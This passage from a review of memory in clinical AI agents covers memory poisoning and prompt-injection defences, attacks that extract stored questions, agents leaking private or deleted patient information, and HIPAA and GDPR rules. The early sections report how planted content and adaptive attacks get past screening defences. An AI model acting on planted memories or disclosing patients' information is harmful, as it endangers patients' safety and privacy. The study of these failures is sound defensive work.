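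One filter, which rejected text to which a language model assigned low probability, cut accuracy on harmless tasks from 94% to 61%, yet planted content still changed 59% of answers. After Gao and colleagues modified the filter, accuracy recovered to 93% and the share of answers changed by planted content fell to 30%.

Hospitals may already have software that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but this software is a poor substitute for a memory check. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the best of four detectors, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Another detector, DataFilter, caught 23% of all attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor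 on a different model, it caught 85% of commands but only 6% of politely worded descriptions. A false allergy entry would be a plain statement, so a detector that looks for commands could easily miss it.

Torres and colleagues built a defence for memory. In its strictest version, a language model scores each new item on seven points, including its source, whether it contains instructions, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision, and a second model checks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. A second stage screens items again at retrieval. With both stages, the average attack success rate fell below 12% for three of the models and to 20% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

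The defence had little effect on most agents' ordinary performance. Llama, however, blocked many legitimate items under the simplest version of the policy. Under the strictest version, it admitted 77% of the planted items, and only the second screen made up for this. ExpeL's performance also tended to decline as the rules became stricter.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, but real ones might. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models optimised instructions to ignore requests in documents to form memories. Kimi K2.6's storage rate for false items meant to influence conversations fell from 95% to 6%, but rose to 65% once the attack could adapt to the instructions. Gemini 3.1 stored none of these items in either case, so how well a defence works may depend on the model.

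### Trust scores and the ageing of entries

A trust score estimates how reliable an item is, and the software stores or retrieves only items that score above a chosen threshold. Sunil and colleagues tested such a system with 101 attacks on their health record agent. The score combined several checks, including whether the agent's code looked safe and whether its answer matched the known solution. A hospital would not have the known solution, so the test was easier than real use would be.

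With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 items for storage and rejected them all. Their scores ranged from 0 to 0.4 out of 1. Only two of the 23 counted as attacks, so most of the rejected items were apparently legitimate. Rejecting everything kept poisoned entries out, but it also left the memory empty, so the agent would have lost the benefit of having one.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system considered 151 items and accepted 82, of which 54 were planted. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, while the 69 rejected items scored 0.4 or less. Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but that could not have helped in this run. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have accepted the same 82 items, and no threshold could have separated the planted items from the legitimate ones because they all had the same score.

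The same model served as both the agent and its guard in each run, so an attack that worked on the agent could also work on the guard. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a proposed change against a trusted database that the agent cannot alter. For example, if an item implied that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, the software could check the hospital's patient register rather than rely on the model to judge whether the item was plausible.

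Scoring items by source creates a particular problem in healthcare. Torres and colleagues give the highest trust to the agent's user, less to colleagues and least to unknown outsiders. When the user is a clinician, it is unclear where a patient belongs on this scale. She may be the only person who knows that she has stopped taking a drug, so a system that gives patients low trust scores could discard true and important information. Lin and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem in a study where stronger penalties for untrusted sources could improve accuracy but also exclude legitimate evidence.

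Ageing reduces an item's trust score over time, so that an old planted item eventually drops out of use. Sunil and colleagues included it in their design, but their results give little evidence of whether it works. In the first run, memory held nothing to age, and in a simulation based on the second, the ageing rule removed none of the 82 items. Ageing also lowers the scores of true items. An allergy that a patient reported ten years ago may matter as much as one reported last week, so a clinical system would need to exempt such facts or ask someone to reconfirm them. An attacker could try to plant a false item among the exempt facts.

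### Separate stores

Separate stores for each user limit how far planted content can spread. All staff using Sunil and colleagues' agent shared one task memory, so one member of staff could affect the answers given to all the others. If each user had a separate store, an attacker's requests would affect only the attacker's own later sessions. Sunil and colleagues did not test separate stores, and Dash and colleagues excluded shared stores from their study, so neither group measured how much protection separation offers.

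Separation prevents users from benefiting from one another's correct examples, which greatly improved accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. One compromise is to keep new examples private and check them again before sharing them, as a system described by Lin and colleagues does.

Patient memory is harder to divide by user, since everyone treating a patient may need the same allergy list. Keeping one store per patient would stop a false letter about one patient from affecting another, but would not protect the patient the letter was about.

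### Repair after an attack

When screening fails, somebody has to remove the planted content without losing the rest of the memory. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking each poisoned agent to clean up its own memory. The agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required legitimate items in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In a clinical setting, such a repair could delete the record of a patient's allergy along with a planted medication entry.

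Successful repair depended on the whole system. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw completely repaired 93% of poisoned cases and Hermes only 24%. A supplier's repair figures for a memory system would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in a different agent.

Software can instead delete a source and everything derived from it, as in Chu's tests, if it has recorded the links. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, which works this way. Deleting 1% of the original messages and replies erased 73% of the derived memories when LinEra summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it summarised four messages or replies at a time. Summarising in smaller units makes repair less destructive because fewer legitimate facts share a source with the false one.

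An operator can also restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. This requires knowing when the attack happened, and it removes legitimate items stored since then unless someone adds them back. Neither restoring a copy nor deleting individual items can recall a referral the agent has already sent or undo a dose a patient has already taken.

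## What does remembering do to patients' privacy?

An agent can also harm a patient by remembering something true. Suppose a woman tells her clinic's agent that she is eight weeks pregnant and that nobody else knows. The agent could tell her sister, who uses the same clinic and rings about a prescription. It could mention the pregnancy in a letter to her employer about a sprained wrist. Even if she hadn't told the agent, it might guess from her questions about nausea and folic acid. If she miscarries and asks the agent to forget the pregnancy, it might delete what she told it but still remind her about her 12-week scan.

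These harms need different safeguards. Checking the caller's identity would protect the patient when her sister calls, but not when the agent writes the letter on the patient's behalf.

### Information that reaches the wrong person

Clinicians sometimes paste text into the wrong chart. Corby and colleagues heard in interviews that a patient who reads the chart can then see someone else's confidential information. A shared memory can cause the same mix-up without anyone pasting anything.

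*GateMem* (2026) tested agents that serve many people from one memory. Its medical part has 21 simulated histories, each with about 15 people, such as clinicians, pharmacists and relatives. Some of its 579 questions came from people entitled to the answer. Others came from people who were not, or asked for information that someone had told the agent to delete. With GPT-5.4, the results included:

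| What the agent reads | Permitted questions answered correctly | Failures to protect information | Failures to forget deleted information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Passages found by search | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Passages found by search, with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| A-Mem | 65.7% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% |

In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. An agent using A-Mem marked its answer as redacted but confirmed that the chart was for the infection. The failure rates also include some answers that disclosed nothing but were not in the form the test required, so the actual disclosure rates were probably a little lower.

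Agents that read the whole history did best, partly because a search can miss the passage about who is allowed to know what. But these histories were only roughly 3,400 tokens each. In MedMemoryBench, a year of conversations with one patient came to about a million tokens, which means few clinics could use this approach for long-term care.

Separating patients' memories also depends on ordinary software working correctly. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that condensed each user's conversations into facts but left the owner field blank, which made those facts readable by everyone. The developers fixed the bug before any outside user was exposed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a service checked which customer an agent belonged to, but not which group within that customer. An agent with a record's identifier could therefore fetch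 that record from a group it was not allowed to read. After a fix in May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

Naming the owner in the text of each memory item can help the model detect a mistake. In the simulated apps of *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents misused another person's login details mainly when the memory had no login details for the current user and presented the other person's as the user's own. Putting the owner's name before or inside each item prevented most of this misuse, but much of it returned when the name was wrong.

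Someone with an ordinary login can also try to extract what an agent has stored. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on EHRAgent, the health record agent that Xiong and colleagues also studied. They stored 200 questions based on intensive care records in its task memory, then sent 30 prompts without knowing how the agent worked. The prompts recovered 50 of the questions. A clinician's question can itself be sensitive, for example if it asks for a named patient's methadone dose.

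Each prompt could reveal only the four stored questions that the agent retrieved for it, and 83% of the prompts revealed all four. Many prompts retrieved the same questions, so the agent retrieved only 55 different ones in total, and the attack recovered nearly all of them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may refuse more often. But if each clinician had a separate task memory, an attacker could extract only their own questions, even if the model never refused.

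### True facts in the wrong setting

Information can also reach someone who is entitled to some of it but doesn't need the rest. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. A man who once stayed in a psychiatric hospital would not expect an agent to mention it when he comes in with a sprained ankle. But if he takes lithium for bipolar disorder, the doctor needs to know before recommending ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to a toxic level. A good agent would warn the doctor about the interaction without mentioning the hospital stay.

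*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make such distinctions. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, on subjects such as health, money and legal troubles. Models received all of a person's details and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan. For each task, GPT-5 judged every detail from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted a detail as necessary or inappropriate to include only if all three judgments agreed.

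Each model wrote every message five times. GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the details in at least one message where they did not belong, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. GPT-4o revealed the fewest, at 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary details, compared with 57% for GPT-5. One message to a financial aid office mentioned that the user's blood pressure medicine had gone up, one to a bank mentioned his weight loss, and one to an emergency department mentioned a withheld bonus.

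These percentages measure leaks accumulated over many messages, not the chance of a leak in any one message. With one version of each message, the share of details GPT-5 had leaked rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. A small risk per message can become a large one over years of care. If an agent had a 1% chance of wrongly disclosing a pregnancy in each message, and the messages were independent, it would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 40 messages.

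Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced leaks, but its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. Adding more inappropriate details to the memory increased leaks without making the messages more complete. This matters for designs such as Polaris 3.0, which do not select among a patient's memories.

The models in CIMemories are now old, and its judgements about privacy came from a model rather than patients. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But newer work finds similar privacy problems. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found that workplace agents shared sensitive information inappropriately in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to show that further training to make a model more helpful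 can make it worse at judging what to share. A supplier that retrains its agent to be more helpful could therefore weaken patients' privacy without changing the agent's memory.

### Inferences the patient never disclosed

An agent can combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and later mentions a booking code. In another session, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might write that the appointment is for counselling.

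MemJoin contains 288 invented cases like this, in which no single session revealed the secret and the final task did not require it. The researchers tested six memory systems with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that they told not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When given the full conversations instead of a memory system, it did so in 22.9% of cases.

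A filter that checks each item before storage cannot prevent this, because the item that makes the others sensitive may arrive months later. The filter in Polaris 3.0 would have no reason to discard an appointment date. Some later controls worked better on the two systems where Yang and colleagues tried them:

- A stronger privacy instruction barely helped one system (13.9% to 13.2%) and roughly halved disclosure in the other (11.1% to 5.9%).
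- Hiding personal details eliminated disclosure, but task completion fell from about 20% to 5% in one system and from 18% to 7% in the other.
- A second model that checked each answer before release nearly eliminated disclosure without reducing overall task completion.

The answer checker was given information about what each task permitted, and a clinic would have to supply that information. A clinic would also want the agent to make some of these inferences. For example, a nurse would want to know that breathlessness, swollen ankles and sudden weight gain suggest worsening heart failure, and the agent would need to tell her without telling the patient's employer.

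An inference can also outlast the evidence for it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They report that ChatGPT's memory tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnoses. A few weeks of poor sleep might become "has insomnia", which goes beyond what the person told ChatGPT and may no longer be true.

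### Why people tell an agent more when it remembers

People tend to confide more in a chatbot as they come to trust it, according to user studies cited in *Remembering Is Not Enough*. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, found that the agent's own remarks also draw out more information. In their example, a user mentions changing shifts. The agent stores this and later assumes in conversation that the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which the agent also stores.

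In one simulation, 300 users were each given 24 attributes, such as age, income and disability, based on US census data. Each user had 80 conversations with an agent that had memory and 80 with one that didn't. In the first conversation, when the memory was still empty, users stated an attribute in about 14% of their messages in both conditions. Overall, they did so in 18.5% of the messages they sent after the agent had replied when it had memory, and 12.1% when it didn't. By the later conversations, a model could correctly infer more of the users' attributes from the record of the agent with memory.

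Simulated users may not behave like patients, but a pilot with eight people had similar results. For every participant, the model inferred more new attributes while memory was on, even though the researchers had asked participants not to state any.

The simulated users had difficulty protecting their privacy. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the truth, and declining to discuss a subject made the model more likely to guess a sensitive answer. Users without health insurance refused to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users did, and refusals shifted the model's next guess towards "not covered". A patient who avoids questions about alcohol could similarly lead an agent to suspect a drinking problem.

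Instructing the agent not to state or assume personal attributes reduced how much could be inferred to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in its answers. A clinical agent could follow such an instruction for income or marital status, but it cannot help a patient manage diabetes without mentioning the diabetes.

Some patients may not realise how much an agent has stored. An earlier study cited by Sanz Ausin and colleagues found that people had privacy concerns when a chatbot repeated their exact words, and preferred that it paraphrase them. Paraphrasing may put patients at ease, but the agent still stores the same information.

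### What remains after deletion

When a patient asks an agent to forget something, deleting the stored item may not be enough. Lin and colleagues point out that one item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. A plan based on the item can also survive, so the woman who miscarried could still get a reminder about her scan.

In the medical part of *GateMem*, agents often revealed deleted information by confirming it. For example, one pharmacist asked whether a deleted instruction had said to ask for a particular manager after 6 pm. The agent should have declined to confirm this. With GPT-5.4, the tested systems failed 2.3% to 9.0% of questions about deleted information. With Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, one of those systems, Mem0, failed 54.8%.

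Deleting everything derived from a source is more thorough but can remove a lot of useful information. In the test of LinEra, deleting 1% of the original messages lowered the system's score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 when it had summarised whole conversations, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when it had summarised four messages at a time. The system could recover some of the lost information by writing new summaries from the remaining messages.

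To make deletion testable, Lin and colleagues define "verified forgetting" as a limit on how often questions can still expose a deleted item. For a deleted item X and a stated set of possible questions, the requirement is

Pr(a question exposes X) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit chosen before the test. If a tester draws 300 independent questions from that set and none exposes the pregnancy, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). This says nothing about kinds of question outside the set, or about someone who can read the database directly. The agent might also work out the pregnancy again from what remains. A fair test would therefore include a comparison agent that never knew about it, as some of the studies reviewed by Lin and colleagues do.

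### What US law requires

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information. Its Privacy Rule covers health plans, claims clearinghouses, providers that conduct standard transactions such as billing electronically, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. If a clinic hires a company whose agent phones patients, HIPAA covers the agent's memories, but it usually doesn't cover the same facts when a patient tells them to an app she has chosen herself. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, even her official records lose HIPAA's protection once her clinic sends them to such an app at her request.

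Other laws partly fill this gap. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, amended in 2024 to cover health apps more clearly, requires many of them to notify users of a breach. A breach includes the company itself sharing data without permission. Washington State's My Health My Data Act gives consumers the right to have their health data deleted, and it defines health data to include inferences drawn from other information.

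Under HIPAA, organisations must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary information. They must also limit what each group of staff can see to what its work requires. This makes it hard to justify giving an agent that only books appointments access to everything stored about a patient. The minimum necessary rule does not apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment, so HIPAA would generally allow an agent to send the man's psychiatric history to the doctor treating his ankle, even though this could surprise him.

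HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy information in their "designated record set", generally within 30 days, and to request amendments. The provider can refuse an amendment if the information is accurate and complete. If it accepts, it must link the amendment to the affected records and make reasonable efforts to tell business associates that may rely on the old version. So a clinic that corrects an allergy in the chart would need to tell the company whose agent holds a copy. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have accurate records deleted.

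Psychotherapy notes have extra protection, and most uses require the patient's written authorisation. But the definition covers only notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. It excludes medication, diagnoses, symptoms and treatment plans. If an agent stores a patient's account of childhood abuse alongside her allergies, that account would probably not meet the definition, even if it is just as intimate as a psychotherapy note.

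A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers substance-use treatment records from federally assisted programmes. Under amendments with a compliance date of February 2026, a patient can give one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations, but nobody can use the records against her in legal proceedings without her consent or a court order. If an agent extracts "in recovery from opioid addiction" from such a record but loses the link to its source, a clinic that receives a subpoena may not realise that the restriction applies.

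No equivalent federal rule covers pregnancy records. In 2024, the government amended HIPAA to restrict disclosures for investigations into lawful reproductive care, but a federal court in Texas struck down most of the amendment in June 2025. A memory that records a pregnancy and its end could therefore expose some patients to legal as well as social risk.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to consumer apps as well as hospitals. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care by professionals bound to secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice interprets health data broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines counts as health data even if the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for someone else. An agent's guess that a woman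 is pregnant would very probably count too.

The GDPR limits data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Under Article 16, patients can have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay, and Article 19 generally requires the organisation to pass the correction on to anyone who has received the data.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs their data, or when they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal basis for processing the data. Exceptions cover data that the law requires the organisation to keep, some data that health professionals process under a duty of secrecy, and data needed for legal claims.

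These exceptions matter because medical records usually have a minimum retention period. Germany's Civil Code requires providers to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. The Dutch period is generally 20 years, but patients can ask for earlier destruction. The provider must then comply unless another person has a substantial interest in the record or a law forbids it. In the United States, HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, but state rules often do. Texas physicians, for example, must generally keep records for at least seven years after the last treatment.

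Suppose the woman who miscarried is a patient in Germany. Her gynaecologist has to keep the record of the pregnancy, and a doctor may need it if she becomes pregnant again. But she may only want the agent to stop mentioning the pregnancy. The clinic could remove it from what the agent retrieves, cancel the scan reminder and keep the official record where authorised clinicians can find it. If the agent had also stored that she was choosing names for the baby, the clinic would have a weaker reason to keep that detail.

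### Is an agent's memory part of the medical record?

The answer affects what patients can see and what a clinic is allowed to delete. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question for agents with persistent memory.

The argument against treating the agent's memory as part of the medical record is that the EHR is already the official account and the memory is only a working aid. The clinic could then delete memories after a few months and honour most requests to forget, rather than keep every remark about a patient's hobbies for ten years. But a US patient might have no HIPAA right to see or amend the memory, and a patient harmed by the agent's advice might find that the evidence had been deleted. In the EU, patients would still have rights of access and correction, because the GDPR applies to personal data whether or not it is part of a medical record.

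The opposite argument is that a memory's use can make it part of HIPAA's designated record set, which includes a provider's medical and billing records and other records used "to make decisions about individuals". A stored remark that leads the Polaris 3.0 agent to recommend daily weighing comes close to this definition, even though the company keeps memories in a separate database. If it qualifies, the patient could ask for a copy and request amendments.

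If the memory also counts as a treatment record under retention laws, the clinic may have to keep it for years, including earlier versions of anything it changes. Germany's Civil Code allows changes to a patient's record only if the original content and the date of the change remain visible. A system that replaced "takes 10 mg" with "takes 5 mg" and kept no earlier version would not comply. Keeping every version protects patients who need evidence, but it leaves more sensitive information for someone to steal or misuse.

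For US providers, the second argument is stronger on access and amendment whenever the agent's memory influences care, because HIPAA's definition depends on how information is used, not where it is stored. State retention rules use their own definitions, so this doesn't mean that clinics must keep every memory as long as the chart. A clinic could reduce the conflict by moving clinically important facts into the chart after someone has checked them, and letting the agent's other memories expire.

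### How consumer assistants handle health memories

Consumer companies mostly set their own rules for separating and deleting memories, within the limits of general privacy law. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described a separate space with its own memories. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats in health conversations, but it would not use health memories in ordinary chats. This would help keep a pregnancy out of a letter to an employer, if the user had mentioned it only in the health space.

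The service is now called Health in ChatGPT. Connected medical records do not create memories directly, but a conversation about a record could create a memory of the record's contents.

When Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in 2025, it gave each project a separate memory and let users read and edit a summary of what Claude had remembered. It also offered incognito chats, which do not add to memory. A user could keep health questions in one project, but would have to choose that project each time.

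Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what the assistant has stored from it. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it told users that they had to delete a memory separately from the chat it came from. OpenAI has since added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. This could make it harder for a user to tell which chat a memory came from.

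Users also make few of these memories deliberately. Zaman and Hoque found that more than 95% of stored memories did not follow an explicit request to remember something. They searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some requests, but probably too few to change the conclusion. They also found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations, although their definition was broad enough to include diet and exercise. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found 12,112 memories belonging to 766 users, or about 16 each. A user who wanted to remove her health information would first have to find which memories contained it.

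## Can clinicians and patients catch what the agent has wrong?

Clinicians and patients catch some errors and miss many others. As Fox and colleagues observe, the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Safeguards for agent memory often similarly assume that a nurse will notice a wrong medication list or the patient will point it out. No published study appears to have put false items into an agent's patient memory and counted how many a clinician noticed, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging AI advice and correcting AI drafts.

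### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A nurse who trusts an agent's memory might repeat an outdated instruction about warfarin, or assume that a patient has no allergies because the agent mentions none.

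A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the group given errors was right in only about 62% of the other three.

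Every participant had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Such training evidently does not remove automation bias, although it may reduce it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

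Experienced clinicians catch more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Clinicians could come to trust an agent's memory in the same way, since most of what it recalls will be right.

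AI advice misled pathology experts less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

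The effect may be smaller in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so physicians were probably not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But comparing whole sets of notes would not detect an occasional error that a physician let through.

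### Replies, visit notes and summaries

Research on AI-drafted replies to patients has mostly measured clinicians' effort rather than the errors they miss. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, and the time savings were inconsistent. Frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking, since a doctor can soften the tone of a message and leave a wrong dose in place. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

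Review removes some errors from visit notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are probably easier to spot than a fluent false sentence. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

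*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated 356 AI-written notes. They reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. These figures count only the errors the physicians noticed. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in the AI-written notes they sign.

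Summaries of a hospital stay are closer to an agent's memory, because they condense many older documents. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten residents had ten minutes with a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether GPT-4 or the patient's own doctor had written it. Senior doctors then compared the edited summaries in 200 evaluations. They judged that the summary first written by a doctor had fewer false statements in 52 evaluations and the one first written by GPT-4 had fewer in 19, and they saw no difference in 129.

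Most of the differences were slight, and the edited AI summaries were more complete. But reviewers who had just read the chart evidently missed some false statements. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The models were old, and they worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own memories could also get events out of order, even with a newer model.

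### Why a stored item is harder to check than a fresh draft

A doctor who reviews a visit note can usually compare it with a conversation they have just heard. A nurse who finds "takes warfarin" in an agent's memory may have no recollection to compare it with, because she may never have met the patient and the call that produced the item may have taken place a year earlier. The pathologists, by contrast, had made their own judgement before they saw the AI's.

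The chart may be wrong, so a reviewer can't always rely on it to check the agent's memory. In one ward round filmed for *Lost in transcription*, a patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note recorded that she denied nausea or vomiting. If an agent had correctly stored the nausea, a reviewer comparing its memory with the note might have deleted the correct entry.

Even when the record contains the correct information, finding it takes work. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated record in which clinicians had increased the dose of a diabetes drug. The AI summary gave worsening diabetes control as the reason, which was plausible because it is a common reason for an increase. The full record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not been done yet.

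In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An error in the agent's memory is therefore likely to remain if a nurse has to open another program and file a request to correct it.

A memory can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Suppose an agent has wrongly stored an aspirin allergy, as one scribe did in Fox and colleagues' audit, and then drafts a plan for a patient with chest pain. The draft leaves out aspirin and does not mention the allergy. Every sentence in it may be true, so to catch the error the doctor has to think of aspirin herself and ask why it is missing. The software could list the memories it supplied for each answer, but in a design like Polaris 3.0, which supplies all of them, the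 list would not show which one affected the answer.

### What patients find in their own records

Patients know what they take and what has happened to them, which gives them an advantage over a reviewer who has never met them. The largest survey of their ability to find errors was done in 2017, before these agents existed. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of patients at three US health systems who could read their doctors' visit notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% had found a mistake. About 42% of those who had found one (roughly one reader in 11) considered it serious, including 10% (about one reader in 48) who considered it very serious.

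Among the very serious mistakes that patients described in enough detail to classify, 27.5% concerned a diagnosis, 23.9% the medical history, 14.0% medicines or allergies, and 8.4% tests or procedures. In 6.5% of the reports, the note contained information about someone else. One patient found a tenfold error in the dose of an infusion. Another had been sober for six years, but the record still described social drinking, and new doctors believed it. An agent that extracted facts from these notes could have stored any of the mistakes.

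Bell and colleagues did not check the reports against the records, and some of the reports may reflect disagreements rather than errors. Only 21.7% of the people invited took part, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A safeguard that relies on patients to find mistakes would protect some patients less than others. In the survey, people with a master's degree or doctorate found mistakes about twice as often as people whose education ended at or before high school (25.6% against 12.0%). Health workers found more mistakes than other patients did. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report a serious mistake than those who mainly spoke English. Nothing suggests that the notes of patients who reported fewer mistakes were more accurate, so the errors in them probably went unnoticed more often. People without internet access could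 not take part, and patients with dementia or severe illness may depend on a relative who does not know every medicine.

Older and sicker patients reported more serious mistakes than younger and healthier ones, perhaps because they have longer records and more reason to read them. Agents for chronic disease mostly serve these same older, sicker patients.

### How often corrections succeed

After finding an error, someone still has to report or correct it. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 61.1% of 445 patients wanted to report errors to a health professional, and 20.4% were willing to correct errors themselves. Of those willing to make corrections, 64% would change the dose of a medicine but only 34% would change a diagnosis.

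*Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a scoping review, found that only 0.2% to 22% of registered users changed their core medical data when they could. The lowest figure comes from an older study of formal requests, in which patients asked for 818 changes over six years and about half of the requests succeeded. TechTarget reports that in a study by the patient-access group OpenNotes, 85% of patients who flagged an error were satisfied with the outcome. The study did not establish how many records were changed, and some patients may have been satisfied with an explanation.

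Others gave up or got no reply. One respondent to Bell and colleagues' survey wrote, "repeatedly attempted to fix this, STILL wrong". Patients in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* also generally struggled to get mistakes corrected. US patients have a legal right to request amendments, but hospital staff interviewed for *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* explained that a clinician must approve any change to medical data.

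A successful correction request may not remove the error either. *Whom Should We Regard as a Legitimate Stakeholder* (O'Neill and DesRoches, 2025) explains that a signed note is a legal document, so clinicians usually add an addendum instead of altering it. The mistake therefore stays in the chart, where an agent can pick it up again. Patients could also ask for a correction to the agent's own memory, but only if they can see what it has stored.

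### Showing the source beside each item

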